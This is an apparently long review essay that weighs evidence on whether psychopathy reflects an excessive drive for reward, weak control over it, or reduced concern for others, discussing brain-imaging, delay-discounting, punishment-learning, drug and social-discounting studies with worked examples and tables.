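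None of the four traits was reliably linked to the brain's reward signal. Disinhibition correlated with it at p = 0.02, but the team had run 16 tests of brain measures, which lowered the corrected threshold to about 0.003. Bold people described themselves as strongly drawn to reward, but their signal was not reliably larger. The 2010 study likewise found no sign of a stronger brain response in people high in fearless dominance, the trait closest to boldness. The people who say they are most drawn to reward may therefore not have the strongest brain responses to it.

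The null result is evidence against a large effect, because with 210 people the study had about a 93% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3, even after correction. It had only about a 50% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. An earlier study by the same team, using a different reward task, also found no evidence of an abnormal approach system.

After these null results, Dickison and colleagues divided participants into thirds on each trait to look for patterns that a simple correlation would miss. The least disinhibited third had the largest reward signal (p = 0.04), which fits the idea that disinhibited people respond less strongly to reward. The researchers had not predicted this result, and they mention that methylphenidate, a drug for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), increases dopamine but reduces disinhibition. If strong dopamine activity usually caused disinhibited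 behavior, the drug should make it worse.

The finding is fragile, though. Testing four traits against three brain measures took 12 analyses, and if these were independent, the chance of at least one false positive at the 5% level would be 46%. The reward positivity appears after people learn whether they have won, so it reflects their response to receiving a reward. The doors task therefore can't show whether disinhibited people respond more strongly while they wait for one. The 2010 study found no difference at receipt either. Scalp electrodes also pick up mostly activity near the surface of the brain, and the nucleus accumbens is deep inside it.

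### How reviews lose null results

Dugré and Potvin note that meta-analyses of brain scans consistently find that the nucleus accumbens is involved in processing reward. This finding is about people in general and does not show whether the response is unusually strong in psychopathic people. The published evidence on that question may be misleading if null results are less likely to be published.

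If the true correlation between a trait and the reward response is 0.2 and 20 teams each scan 24 people, on average only about three teams will find a significant positive correlation, and each will report a value above 0.4. A reader who sees only those papers will conclude that the effect is consistent and at least twice its real size. A meta-analysis that combines only published peaks of activity would have the same problem, because a study that finds nothing in a region has no peak there to include.

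Reviews can also omit published null results. In *Is the Psychopathic Brain an Artifact of Coding Bias?* (2021), Jalava, Griffiths and colleagues compared structural brain-scanning studies that used the PCL-R with the reviews that summarized them. The reviews reported a smaller proportion of null findings than the original studies did. Jalava and colleagues argue that this may have made brain abnormalities in psychopaths seem more consistent than they are.

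They examined studies of brain structure, so their result doesn't show how much bias there is in research on reward responses. But it bears directly on the claim that psychopaths have a larger striatum. The striatum section of *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* describes several studies that found larger volumes and a few with contrary results. It leaves out two studies by Ermer and colleagues that reported no relationship with striatal volume, although the review cites one of them for its findings in other regions. Korponay and colleagues discuss both studies, which searched the whole brain rather than focusing on the striatum and so could have missed a modest difference.

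Summaries of the reward studies can also be one-sided. Denomme and colleagues write that adults with psychopathic traits show "consistently heightened sensitivity" to many rewards in the ventral striatum, but the psychopathic prisoners studied by Pujara and colleagues did not respond more strongly on average than other prisoners.

### Which phase, traits and people show the effect?

The table lists the main tests of the reward response since 2010.

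| Study | People | Task or comparison | Trait measure | Result in people with stronger traits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bjork and colleagues | Adult volunteers | Anticipation of money | Self-reported psychopathic traits | Stronger response in the ventral striatum |
| Pujara and colleagues | 41 male prisoners | Gains and losses of money | PCL-R | No average difference between groups |
| Geurts and colleagues | 14 psychopathic offenders, 20 non-offenders | Expectation of reward | Impulsive-antisocial traits | Stronger in offenders and high-trait non-offenders |
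| Sutherland and Fishbein | 28 adults, 12 with past drug abuse | Blood flow during risky choices | Self-reported callous and manipulative traits | Weaker in the second run |
| Cope and colleagues | 137 drug-dependent prisoners | Drug pictures against neutral pictures | PCL-R | Weaker, mainly with Factor 2 |
| Denomme and colleagues | 105 people on probation or parole | Drug videos against food videos | PCL-R | Depended on years of drug use |
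| Huang and colleagues | Healthy adolescents | Reward anticipation | Callous-unemotional traits | No link after adjustment for externalizing problems |
| Hawes and colleagues | 995 young people | Reward anticipation and receipt | Behavior disorder, with or without callous-unemotional traits | Weaker or normal striatal response before the reward, stronger after it |
| Dickison and colleagues | 210 adults | Electrical response to wins and losses | Four psychopathic traits | No reliable link |

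The original claim was about adults with strong impulsive-antisocial traits who are anticipating a reward they can actually get. Only the studies by Bjork and Geurts clearly match all of these conditions, and both found the effect. That is a better record than a simple count of positive and negative results would suggest. But both studies were small, and selective publication favors small studies with positive results.

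The large studies are inconclusive because Dickison and colleagues measured only reward receipt and Hawes and colleagues studied children. But if reward hypersensitivity is a lifelong trait that leads to antisocial behavior, children with behavior disorders should already show it, which is hard to reconcile with the ABCD results. The strong response might develop during adolescence, or it might occur only in a subgroup and be hidden when results are averaged. In either case, reward hypersensitivity would be a narrower explanation of psychopathy than the 2010 study seemed to suggest.

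A better test would include adult offenders and non-offenders in the same sample, scan them during both phases of the incentive delay task, and record their drug use in detail. Dickison and colleagues calculated that a single test needs 191 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2. Comparing men with women, or people with and without drug problems, would require many more.

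## Is the drive for reward too strong, or is control over it too weak?

Buckholtz's team suggested in 2010 that a strong response to reward could come from an over-reactive reward system or from weak restraint by other brain regions. A later study of prisoners by the same laboratory found signs of both. Other experiments suggest that psychopathic people have trouble using bad outcomes to guide their behavior. If so, an ordinary desire for reward would be enough to determine what they do.

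### Money now or more money later

For *Disrupted Prefrontal Regulation of Striatal Subjective Value Signals in Psychopathy* (2017), Hosking, Kastman and colleagues scanned 49 male prisoners. Buckholtz was the senior author, and the co-authors included Joseph Newman, who had come to explain psychopathy by attention rather than reward. The team drove a mobile scanner to two medium-security prisons in Wisconsin, according to Harvard Gazette's *When brains overvalue immediate rewards* (2017). Kolla, Tully and Bertsch (2023), in *Neural correlates of aggression in personality disorders*, give the men's average PCL-R score as 23.5, so many of them scored below the usual cut-off of 30.

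In the scanner, the men chose between a smaller sum of money sooner and a larger sum later. People usually value a reward less the longer they have to wait for it, which psychologists call delay discounting. The standard formula is

V = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, V is what the delayed reward is worth to the person now, and k is the person's discount rate. A higher k means more impatience.

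Suppose a man can have $20 today or $25 in four weeks. If his discount rate, k, is 0.05 per week, the $25 is worth 25 / (1 + 0.05 × 4) = $20.83 to him now, so he waits. If his k is 0.10, it is worth only $17.86, and he takes the $20. The table adds two men who want any amount of money 1.5 times as much as other people do.

| Person | Value of $20 today | Value of $25 in four weeks | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
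| Patient (k = 0.05) | 20.00 | 20.83 | Waits |
| Impatient (k = 0.10) | 20.00 | 17.86 | Takes $20 now |
| Patient with a strong drive | 30.00 | 31.25 | Waits |
| Impatient with a strong drive | 30.00 | 26.79 | Takes $20 now |

The strong drive multiplies both values equally, so it doesn't change the choice. Choices in this task measure impatience and can't show whether someone wants money more than other people do.

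Brain activity might show whether the drive for reward is too strong or control over it is too weak. The researchers modeled the men's choices to estimate how much each option was worth to them, then looked for brain activity that varied with this value. In more psychopathic men, the value of the options had a stronger effect on activity in the nucleus accumbens.

Yet the more psychopathic men apparently behaved no more impatiently than the others. In *Value preference in forensic population*, a review of delay discounting in offenders, Sebalo, Darashkevich and colleagues (2025) report that the men's discount rates had no significant link to psychopathy or to the number of convictions.

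This is hard to reconcile with Buckholtz's suggestion, in the Harvard Gazette, that psychopathic people may "overrepresent the value of immediate reward." If they overvalued immediate rewards in particular, they should have taken the smaller, sooner sum more often. A stronger response to all rewards, immediate or delayed, fits the results better. It could still lead to crime, because a thief weighs the reward against punishment and harm, not against another reward. But the task didn't include such a choice, so it's unknown whether the stronger signal affects what these men do.

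*A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* attributes the findings mainly to affective-interpersonal traits, whereas the 2010 study linked a strong reward response to impulsive-antisocial ones. This conflict may be partly due to measurement, because the 2010 study used the PPI, which only partly matches the PCL-R. Even so, the reward account predicts that the excess will go with impulsive rule-breaking, but the review linked it mainly to callousness and manipulation.

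### A weaker link to the prefrontal cortex

Hosking and colleagues also measured how closely activity in the nucleus accumbens tracks activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes. This connection was weaker in more psychopathic men. Buckholtz told Harvard Gazette that the striatum assigns value to actions "without much temporal context" and depends on the prefrontal cortex to predict their consequences. He thinks the weak connection may be why the response to reward is so strong.

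One result supports him. Across the sample, men with a stronger connection had a weaker value signal in the nucleus accumbens, as expected if the prefrontal cortex suppresses the signal. This relationship disappeared as psychopathy increased, which Hosking and colleagues interpret as a breakdown of regulation. But activity in two regions can vary together because either region influences the other or because a third influences both. And if connection strength did not predict the value signal among the most psychopathic men, it can't explain why some of those men responded more strongly to reward than others.

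Men with weaker regulation also had more criminal convictions. Harvard Gazette reports that the researchers could "accurately predict" how many, but the team scanned the men after they had been convicted. Years of drug use, violence or prison could have changed the connection by then. Convictions count only the crimes for which someone got caught, so they may partly measure carelessness. They also do little to separate the two explanations, because men with a stronger value signal had more convictions too, according to Kolla and colleagues.

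Other studies have found stronger connections between the striatum and parts of the prefrontal cortex, rather than a general weakness. The Wisconsin team that measured the size of the striatum in prisoners found that impulsive-antisocial traits were associated with stronger connectivity between the nucleus accumbens and the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobes. The Dutch study of reward expectation found a stronger connection between the striatum and a different part of the prefrontal cortex in psychopathic offenders. A stronger connection might mean that frontal regions have to work harder to restrain the striatum, or that they help plan how to get the reward.

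Where a weak connection does appear, it may not be specific to reward. Kolla and colleagues describe a study of 18 violent offenders, most of them with antisocial personality disorder, and 26 non-offenders who played a game that provoked them. The offenders retaliated more, their striatum responded more strongly to the provocation, and its connection to the prefrontal cortex was weaker. This resembles the pattern in the Wisconsin prisoners, but the trigger was an insult or a loss. Either revenge is rewarding for such men or their prefrontal cortex is poor at restraining strong impulses of any kind.

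### Are psychopathic offenders unusually impatient?

If weak control explains psychopathic behavior, psychopathic people should often take a small reward now over a larger one later. Offenders in general do this. In the Sebalo review, seven of the nine studies that compared offenders with other people found that offenders discounted delayed rewards more steeply.

The difference can be large. In a New Zealand study of 63 prisoners and 70 non-offenders, the non-offenders on average considered $1,000 now equal to $2,520 in a year, while the prisoners considered it equal to $8,183. By the formula above, these answers correspond to a k of about 1.5 per year for the non-offenders and 7.2 for the prisoners. Some of this gap may be reasonable, because people whose lives have been unstable have less reason to expect the money to arrive. Other studies found smaller differences, and steep discounting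 has been linked more clearly to crime in general than to violence.

For psychopathy, the findings conflict, and some go in the opposite direction. Besides the results from the Wisconsin prisoners, there is a study in which violent offenders with psychopathy did not differ from other men on a gambling task that made them wait before they could place a larger bet. In 1985, Brown and Gutsch offered prisoners a choice between a small amount of goods such as cigarettes or chocolate immediately and larger amounts after six hours, two days or a week. In the review's table of results, primary psychopaths chose the longest delay more often than secondary psychopaths or the other prisoners.

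Newman and two colleagues found something similar in 1992, with 158 prisoners who pressed buttons to earn five cents at a time. In one version, they could press one button immediately for a 40% chance of the money, or wait ten seconds and press another for an 80% chance. Psychopathic men with low anxiety chose the immediate option less often than other low-anxiety men. Sebalo and colleagues rate this as the only poor-quality study in their review, so it is weak evidence. If the two older results are right, however, the classic low-anxiety psychopath has no general difficulty waiting for what he wants.

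Patient people can still be dangerous. One study in the review found that steep discounting among former prisoners was associated with impulsive, reactive criminal thinking but not with planned criminal thinking. The reviewers also mention research on people without criminal records in which those with aggressive or sadistic traits were more willing than others to put off a small revenge to inflict a greater one later. Such a person would look well controlled on a task about waiting for money.

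Impatience is also easier to change than we would expect if a lasting brain abnormality caused it. Prisoners who watched someone else choose larger, delayed rewards made more patient choices for up to a month. People with cocaine problems, including former prisoners, showed a similar effect after imagining their own future. Neither study shows that these people went on to commit fewer crimes. Both suggest, though, that some impatient offenders are able to wait but don't think of doing so.

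### Learning what to avoid

Punishment can fail to restrain someone who never learns which actions lead to it, who knows but doesn't mind, or who minds but doesn't hold back. Passive avoidance tasks test whether people learn which actions are punished, because players must find out by trial and error which stimuli gain points and which lose them. In 2004, James Blair and colleagues reported that psychopathic offenders learned normally from reward but not from punishment.

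This favors a problem with punishment over an excess of drive, although a strong drive could produce some of the same errors. Suppose a player thinks a stimulus is equally likely to win or lose him 700 points. For an ordinary person, responding is worth 350 − 350 = 0. For a player who counts gains at one and a half times their value, it is worth 525 − 350 = +175. For a player who counts losses at only two thirds of their value, it is worth 350 − 233 = +117. Both of these players would respond. But once a player knows that a stimulus always loses him points, no level of drive makes it worth responding to. Errors that continue after a lot of practice are therefore better evidence of poor learning from punishment.

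*The Effect of Reduced Learning Ability on Avoidance in Psychopathy* cites a simulation that supports this interpretation, in which a model with a weakened association between stimuli and punishment reproduced the performance of psychopathic offenders. It also cites a study of adolescents with conduct problems, whose brain signals followed the value of their actions less closely than those of other adolescents. This is the opposite of the stronger value signal in the Wisconsin prisoners, and suggests that some antisocial young people are poor at learning about value in general.

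A later test with Blair's task gave a weaker result. *Cool and Hot Executive Function Impairments in Violent Offenders* (De Brito, Viding and colleagues, 2013) compared violent offenders who had both antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy with offenders who had only the disorder, and with non-offenders. Both offender groups tended to respond to the punished stimuli more often than the non-offenders did, but the difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). Poor avoidance may therefore be common among violent men whether or not they are psychopathic. The size of the penalty, from 1 to 2,000 points, had no detectable effect on errors in any group.

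Anxiety may explain some of the inconsistency. *Psychopathy-related traits and the use of reward and social information* reports that Newman's group found poor passive avoidance mainly in psychopathic people with low anxiety. In the paper's own experiment, fearless and stress-resistant people made less use of past rewards, so they showed no sign of a strong drive for reward.

### Threats and regrets that don't change behavior

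Other experiments suggest that psychopathic people can notice a threat, or feel bad about a loss, without changing what they do. In *Psychopathic tendency in violent offenders is associated with reduced aversive Pavlovian inhibition*, Geurts, von Borries and colleagues (2022) tested 15 violent offenders from a Dutch forensic hospital (average PCL-R score 30.7) and 18 hospital employees with no criminal record.

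In the first stage of the experiment, the men learned, by winning and losing money, when to press a button to steer a dot through a symbol or away from it, and when to do nothing. They then saw three kinds of pictures, paired with sounds. One kind came with a juice they liked half the time, another came with a bitter drink half the time, and the third came with nothing. Finally, they played the money game again with these pictures filling the background. Which response would win did not depend on the picture, so any effect a picture had on the game had to come from its association with the drink.

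Pictures associated with the bitter drink made men across the whole sample less likely to press when pressing meant approaching the symbol, and more likely to press when it meant moving away. The researchers expected the offenders to be less affected than the employees, but found no significant difference. Psychopathy mattered only within the offender group, where the pictures had a weaker inhibiting effect on men with higher PCL-R scores. The published statistics correspond to a correlation of about 0.70, but with 15 men the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.30 to 0.89.

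Lack of fear is an unlikely explanation. While the men were learning what the pictures meant, those with higher PCL-R scores had a stronger response to the pictures associated with the bitter drink in the amygdala, a region involved in detecting threats. They responded to the threat when it was the focus of the task, but it affected them less when it was in the background of a game, which is close to what Newman's attention theory predicts. However, ignoring an irrelevant picture isn't a mistake, and may even help a man play better. The result concerns an automatic restraint on action, and is only weak evidence of how these men weigh real consequences.

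People feel regret about the consequences of their own choices. Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues studied it with a gambling task in *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making* (2016). In tasks of this type, players choose between two gambles and then see what the other one would have paid. Most people feel worse about a loss if the gamble they rejected would have won, and they learn to avoid gambles they are likely to regret.

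People who scored high on psychopathy felt at least as bad as other people after such outcomes. But the prospect of regret did not guide their choices, and those it guided least had been in prison more often. Baskin-Sommers and colleagues suggest that psychopathic people have trouble combining what they know about costs and rules with the value of what is in front of them. A strong drive might have a similar effect if the chance of a large win outweighed the regret they expected. To rule this out, researchers would have to show that the size of the possible win attracted psychopathic people no more than it attracted others.

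This regret was about the player's own losses, which is different from guilt about someone else's. In *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness*, people with higher PPI scores said they would feel less guilty about returning less money to a partner who had trusted them (r = −0.33). So a person might feel regret normally and still have little concern for others.

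The same distinction complicates a study of cheating. *Reduced engagement of the anterior cingulate cortex in the dishonest decision-making* (2018) reports on 67 prisoners who had repeated chances to win money dishonestly during fMRI. As predicted, more psychopathic men showed less activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, which responds when impulses conflict. The lower activity could reflect weak control, but it could also come from a man with excellent self-control who sees nothing wrong with cheating and so has no conflict to resolve.

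### Why do stimulants reduce crime?

Dickison and colleagues pointed out that methylphenidate, an ADHD drug, raises dopamine but reduces disinhibition. Using Swedish registers, Lichtenstein and colleagues reported in 2012 that people with ADHD committed fewer crimes while taking medication. Both observations are hard to reconcile with the idea that too much dopamine makes people antisocial.

A newer Swedish analysis, *ADHD drug treatment and risk of suicidal behaviours, substance misuse, accidental injuries* (2025), found a similar but modest effect. It used the records of 148,581 people newly diagnosed with ADHD to imitate a randomized trial, comparing those who started medication within three months of diagnosis with those who didn't over two years. Those who started had 65.1 first recorded crimes per 1,000 person-years, compared with 76.1 for the others, a 13% reduction after adjustment.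 Substance misuse was 15% lower. About 88% of those who started took methylphenidate.

People who accept treatment may have more stable lives than people who don't, and statistical adjustment can't remove every such difference. Randomized trials could, but there is little such evidence from prisons. *A Remedy for Crime?* found three randomized trials of ADHD drugs in inmates, and only one of the research groups reported on reoffending, in a follow-up of 25 people.

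The findings are a problem for the simplest version of the reward account, but they don't refute it. The Swedish researchers selected people for ADHD, and most people with ADHD are not callous or manipulative. Methylphenidate also increases norepinephrine, and it may work by strengthening control. Raising dopamine for hours is also different from responding more strongly to signs of reward. Buckholtz's volunteers took amphetamine, which doctors also prescribe for ADHD, so a large dopamine release after taking it doesn't mean it worsens behavior.

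A small experiment in the review by Sebalo and colleagues bears more directly on this question. Eleven men with criminal convictions and no history of ADHD repeatedly chose between five cents after five seconds and 15 cents after 15 seconds. They chose the quicker reward less often after taking methylphenidate.

If a drug reduces impulsive choices, better control could explain the change, but so could a stronger drive for reward. Suppose a man chooses between 5 cents after 5 seconds and 15 cents after 15 seconds, and waiting, like effort, subtracts from a reward's value, at one point per second. If he values each cent at 0.9 points, the quick reward is worth 4.5 − 5 = −0.5 and the slow one 13.5 − 15 = −1.5, so he prefers the quick one. If the drug raises the value of a cent to 1.1 points, the totals become +0.5 and +1.5, and he waits because he values money more. A drug could therefore reduce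 impulsive choices without weakening the pull of reward.

Serotonin drugs also made some offenders more patient. In two small studies, men on parole with a history of conduct disorder chose the immediate reward less often after taking fenfluramine, which releases serotonin. A third study found no significant effect with a related form of the drug. Paroxetine, an antidepressant that increases serotonin activity, had an effect similar to fenfluramine's in 12 men. Geurts and colleagues add that unpleasant cues inhibited healthy volunteers less after their serotonin was lowered, as in the offenders with high PCL-R scores. These results and the earlier finding that citalopram makes people more averse to harm suggest that some antisocial behavior occurs because bad consequences have too little influence. No comparable drug study shows that psychopathic people become less antisocial when reward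 attracts them less.

### How the findings divide between drive and control

In the table, control includes learning from punishment and acting on expected costs, as well as stopping an impulse.

| Finding | What it favors |
|---|---|
| Stronger value signal in the nucleus accumbens | Drive, or both if weak regulation causes it |
| Weaker connection to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Control, but the direction of cause is unknown |
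| Steeper discounting in offenders generally | Control, but without a consistent link to psychopathy |
| Poor learning from punishment with normal learning from reward | Control |
| Unpleasant cues that restrain more psychopathic offenders less | Control, but only within a group of 15 men |
| Regret that does not guide choices | Control, unless large wins attract these people more |
| Less conflict-related activity when cheating is possible | Control or little concern for others |
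| Less crime among people taking ADHD drugs | Neither clearly, but it counts against a simple excess of dopamine |

More of these findings favor weak control, partly because most of the experiments focused on losses, threats or delays and could easily have missed an excess of drive. In the Dutch experiment, however, unpleasant cues restrained the violent offenders as a group about as much as the hospital employees, so a failure of this kind of restraint can't be enough to explain their violence. Geurts and colleagues suggest that criminal psychopathy may appear only when weak restraint combines with an excessive influence of reward. They couldn't test this because earlier work had shown that their task does not detect the effect of pleasant cues.

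## Is concern for other people intact in psychopathy?

According to the strong form of the reward theory, psychopathic people care about others roughly as much as anyone does, but reward outweighs their concern. Most experiments on drive and control can't test this, because participants could harm only themselves. Research on empathy, moral judgment and generosity can test it, and most of that research counts against the strong form. Many psychopathic people can respond to someone else's pain if asked to, but they are less likely to do so on their own, and they give up less to benefit others.

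### Imagining someone else's pain

Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, scanned 121 male prisoners while they looked at pictures of hands and feet in everyday accidents, such as a finger caught in a door. The men had to imagine the accident happening to themselves in half of the blocks and to someone else in the other half. The main analysis compared 37 men who scored 30 or more on the PCL-R with 40 who scored 20 or less. The researchers matched the groups for past drug abuse and dependence, which many reward studies fail to do.

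When the highly psychopathic men imagined being hurt themselves, their anterior insula and midcingulate cortex, regions that usually respond to pain, were more active than those of the low scorers. When they imagined someone else being hurt, their insula was less active than the low scorers'. Men with higher Factor 1 scores also had a weaker amygdala response (r = −0.26).

This contrast counts against a general insensitivity to bad outcomes, which should also weaken a man's response to his own pain. In the choice rule, it suggests a low weight on harm to others (c) and a normal weight on harm to oneself (b). The evidence is indirect, though, because brain activity during imagined pain doesn't measure how much real pain would deter someone.

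The result is also a problem for the strong form of the reward theory, which predicts a normal response to other people's distress when there is nothing to gain by ignoring it.

The highly psychopathic men also had more activity in the ventral striatum when they imagined someone else in pain. Decety and colleagues suggest that these men may find other people's distress pleasurable or exciting. The researchers attribute the effect to Factor 1 and not Factor 2, but their detailed results list a link with both, and the statistic for Factor 2 is slightly larger. The reported correlation with Factor 1 was only 0.21, which accounts for less than 5% of the variation. Activity in this region is also not enough to show that the men enjoyed what they imagined.

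### Being able to respond and being moved to respond

*Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy* points out that participants in most studies of emotion in psychopathy just watch or listen while researchers record their reactions. A psychopathic participant may react weakly because they are paying attention to something else or have little motivation to respond, so a weak reaction doesn't prove that they are unable to respond.

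Harma Meffert and colleagues tested this possibility in *Reduced spontaneous but relatively normal deliberate vicarious representations in psychopathy* (2013). They scanned the brains of 18 psychopathic offenders and 26 comparison participants while they watched videos of emotional interactions between hands, including some in which a hand was hurt. The participants also experienced similar interactions themselves, so the researchers could identify the brain regions involved in the experience.

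These regions were less active in the psychopathic offenders than in the comparison group when participants simply watched the videos. The difference became much smaller when the researchers told everyone to empathize with the people in the videos. Christian Keysers, one of the researchers, said in The Scientist's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* that psychopathic criminals have empathy but "have a switch to turn it on and off," and that it seems to be off by default.

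The men in the study by Decety and colleagues also had instructions, yet the highly psychopathic ones still responded weakly to another person's pain. The wording may explain the difference, because someone can imagine an accident happening to another person without trying to feel anything, whereas Meffert's team specifically asked participants to feel. Or Meffert's study, which was smaller, may have missed a difference that remained after the instruction. *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, a review, also cautions that conclusions about the offenders' empathy are somewhat speculative because Meffert's evidence comes entirely from brain activity.

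*Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others* (Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers, 2018) found a similar split in prisoners' ability to take another person's point of view. In the usual task, a participant sees a figure in a room with dots on the walls and has to say how many dots he can see from his own position. Most people do worse if the figure can see a different number, because they register the figure's view even though it is irrelevant. Psychopathic prisoners did not show this interference, but they performed much like the other prisoners when the task required them to take the figure's perspective.

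Prisoners who showed less of this interference had more assault charges. But knowing how many dots someone can see is very different from caring whether they get hurt. The correlation also can't show that failing to notice other people's perspectives leads to violence.

Questionnaire research also suggests that how well people understand others and how much they share others' feelings can vary independently. *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, a systematic review, describes a study of 110 adults in which those with more psychopathic traits shared other people's emotions less but were no worse at working out what others were thinking. People with more autistic traits showed the opposite pattern.

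A weak automatic response can't by itself explain callousness, because it also occurs in people who are not callous. In *Reply*, a letter about their 2013 study, Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) discuss evidence that autistic people can also respond fairly normally when instructions encourage them to, but not otherwise. Autism doesn't usually involve exploiting or hurting others, so how a person acts after noticing someone's distress must also matter.

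The ability to take another person's perspective can help someone exploit them. A con man may understand how lonely his victim is and use this to take her money. *Thinking about Others' Minds*, a study of boys with conduct problems and callous-unemotional traits, describes this pattern as a reduced tendency to think about other minds despite a largely intact ability to do so. It also cites research in which such children were aggressive even toward someone who showed distress, especially when the children stood to gain something.

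That last finding fits the reward account, because a larger gain makes harm more likely, but it is equally consistent with little concern for others. A child who cares only slightly about another child's distress still needs some reason to hit him, and a small gain such as a toy is enough.

A defender of the reward theory could argue that years of pursuing rewards make ignoring others a habit for psychopathic people. This would explain why they respond weakly to others even when no reward is available. It would also mean that their concern is no longer intact, because their strong drive for rewards would have originally caused their callousness rather than overriding normal concern.

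*Psychopathy Unmasked* (2025), by the philosopher Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, challenges the idea that psychopaths have no empathy or conscience. The brain studies partly support him. A correlation of −0.26 between Factor 1 and the amygdala response leaves over 90% of the variation unexplained, so many high scorers must respond about as strongly as many low scorers. But even a modest average deficit is evidence against the strong form of the reward theory, which does not predict any deficit.

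### Knowing that harm is wrong

Psychopathic people can usually say which acts are wrong. In *Neural networks underlying implicit and explicit moral evaluations in psychopathy* (Yoder, Harenski and colleagues, 2015), 88 male prisoners viewed short sequences of pictures in which one person hurt or helped another. In the first half of the experiment, the men said whether each scene took place indoors, and in the second half, they said whether the action was wrong. Men with high PCL-R scores were as accurate as men with low scores on both questions.

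However, the more psychopathic men showed less activity in the amygdala and anterior cingulate cortex when they judged whether the actions were wrong. They may have reached the same answers with less emotional involvement. But the scenes were easy to judge, so the task was unlikely to reveal a subtle problem with moral reasoning.

The study provides only weak evidence that harm activates the reward system in psychopathic men. In men with higher Factor 1 scores, the dorsal striatum responded more strongly to harm than to help. But when the question was about the location, the caudate, which is part of the dorsal striatum, responded less strongly to harm than to help in men who were more psychopathic. The study also used a lenient statistical threshold, so some of these differences may be false positives.

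Studies of harder moral dilemmas give conflicting results. In a typical dilemma, participants decide whether to kill one person to save five. Yoder and colleagues cite research in which prisoners with higher PCL-R scores were more likely to accept the killing, but also several small studies that did not find this. In *Rational, emotional, or both?*, offenders with stronger interpersonal and antisocial traits were more willing to sacrifice one person for others, while those with stronger affective traits were less willing. Both links appeared only when the task included feedback about emotions.

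Willingness to kill in a dilemma is hard to interpret as a lack of concern. If it were one, the offenders with the shallowest emotions should have been the most willing. A person may also choose to sacrifice one life because he cares about the other five. And people give up nothing by answering, so their answers can't show how much they would give up to prevent harm.

### What will people give up to spare others?

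The money-for-shocks task described earlier puts a price on harm. *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* explains how researchers make the choices realistic. They first adjust the strength of the shocks to each volunteer's own pain scale, then make the volunteer the decider and an assistant, posing as another participant, the receiver. Volunteers know their choices are anonymous, so those choices depend less on punishment and reputation and more on concern for the receiver.

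In Crockett's first experiment with this task, published in 2014, people were also more averse to shocking a stranger than to shocking themselves. According to *Modeling Morality in 3‐D*, the model that best described their decisions had separate values for harm to oneself and harm to others. Explaining psychopathic behavior by little concern for others requires this separation.

In the 2015 experiment, levodopa, which raises dopamine levels, slightly reduced the extra weight that people gave to a stranger's pain. If dopamine weakens concern for others, a person with an unusually reactive dopamine system might both want rewards more and care less about harming people to get them. But the effect was small and the volunteers were healthy, so the experiment can't establish this for psychopathy.

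The closest comparable test of psychopathic traits is the dementia study mentioned earlier, *Reduced harm aversion relates to antisocial behaviors and orbitofrontal atrophy in dementia* (Phan, Lee and colleagues, 2025). It compared 23 patients with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia, which often leads to lying, stealing or other antisocial behavior, with 20 patients with Alzheimer's disease.

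The patients with frontotemporal dementia were less averse to harming both others and themselves, with κ lower by about 0.33 for the other person and 0.32 for themselves. As in the earlier examples, this pattern fits a strong drive for money or insensitivity to all negative consequences better than a selective loss of concern for others.

The link with callous traits is also less selective than it first appeared. Patients with stronger callous traits were less averse to shocking themselves (p = 0.04) as well as others (p = 0.004), and the two associations did not differ significantly in strength. Patients' scores for attention, memory and executive function were unrelated to either aversion, so these results don't support an explanation based on weak control.

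No one received shocks in this study, and the patients knew it. *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity* also used a hypothetical version of the task, and people still chose the less harmful option more often for a stranger (46% of trials) than for themselves (37%). But *What we say and what we do* found that people put their own gain first more often when the money and pain were real. If ordinary people exaggerate their kindness more than psychopathic people do, hypothetical choices will make the difference between the two groups look too large.

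A much larger study, *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting* (Nero, Dressel and colleagues, 2025), measured how much people would give up for others. It compared 288 American adults who scored in roughly the top 5% on a psychopathy questionnaire with 427 others. Most of the high scorers found the study after taking the questionnaire on a website about psychopathy. About 86% of the high scorers said they had committed at least one crime, compared with 42% of the comparison group.

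The participants imagined a list of 100 people, from the person closest to them to a stranger, and named real people at seven positions. For each one, they chose between keeping a sum of money, from $75 to $155, and splitting $150 equally. Someone who turned down $155 for himself in order to share was giving up $80 to provide the other person with $75. The researchers described how this generosity falls with social distance using the formula

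v = V₀ / (1 + kN)

where v is the amount the person will give up, V₀ is a constant starting value, N is the other person's position on the list, and k is how quickly generosity falls. With a V₀ of $80 and a k of 0.05, someone would give up about $76 for the closest person, $53 for the tenth and $13 for the hundredth. With a k of 0.25, the amounts would be $64, $23 and $3.

Generosity fell much more steeply among the highly psychopathic participants. Across all participants, total psychopathy scores correlated at 0.43 with the logarithm of k, the discount rate. In a model that included boldness, meanness and disinhibition, only meanness predicted steeper discounting. This suggests that concern for others is weak mainly in people with callous traits, and that impulsiveness adds little.

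However, a strong desire for money could also raise k. Suppose someone values other people normally, with a k of 0.05, but wants money 50% more than most people do. He would give up only two thirds of the usual amounts, or about $51, $36 and $9. Because the formula keeps V₀ constant, it would treat this as a steeper fall in generosity. Meanness combines the pursuit of resources with disregard for others, so its link to k doesn't show which of the two is responsible. But if a strong desire for money were the main cause, disinhibition should probably have predicted k too, since the reward theory links a strong drive for reward to impulsive-antisocial traits.

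Weak concern, as measured by this task, also accounted for only about 4% of the difference in antisocial behavior between the two groups, and for almost none of the link between psychopathy and antisocial behavior when the researchers analyzed psychopathy as a continuous trait. Differences in how much people value others may therefore not be the main reason some break rules or become violent. Alternatively, sharing imaginary money may be a poor measure of whether someone would hurt another person. Nero and colleagues cite a meta-analysis that found similar discounting with real and hypothetical rewards, but sharing money is still different from refraining from violence.

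### Kindness, cruelty and power as rewards

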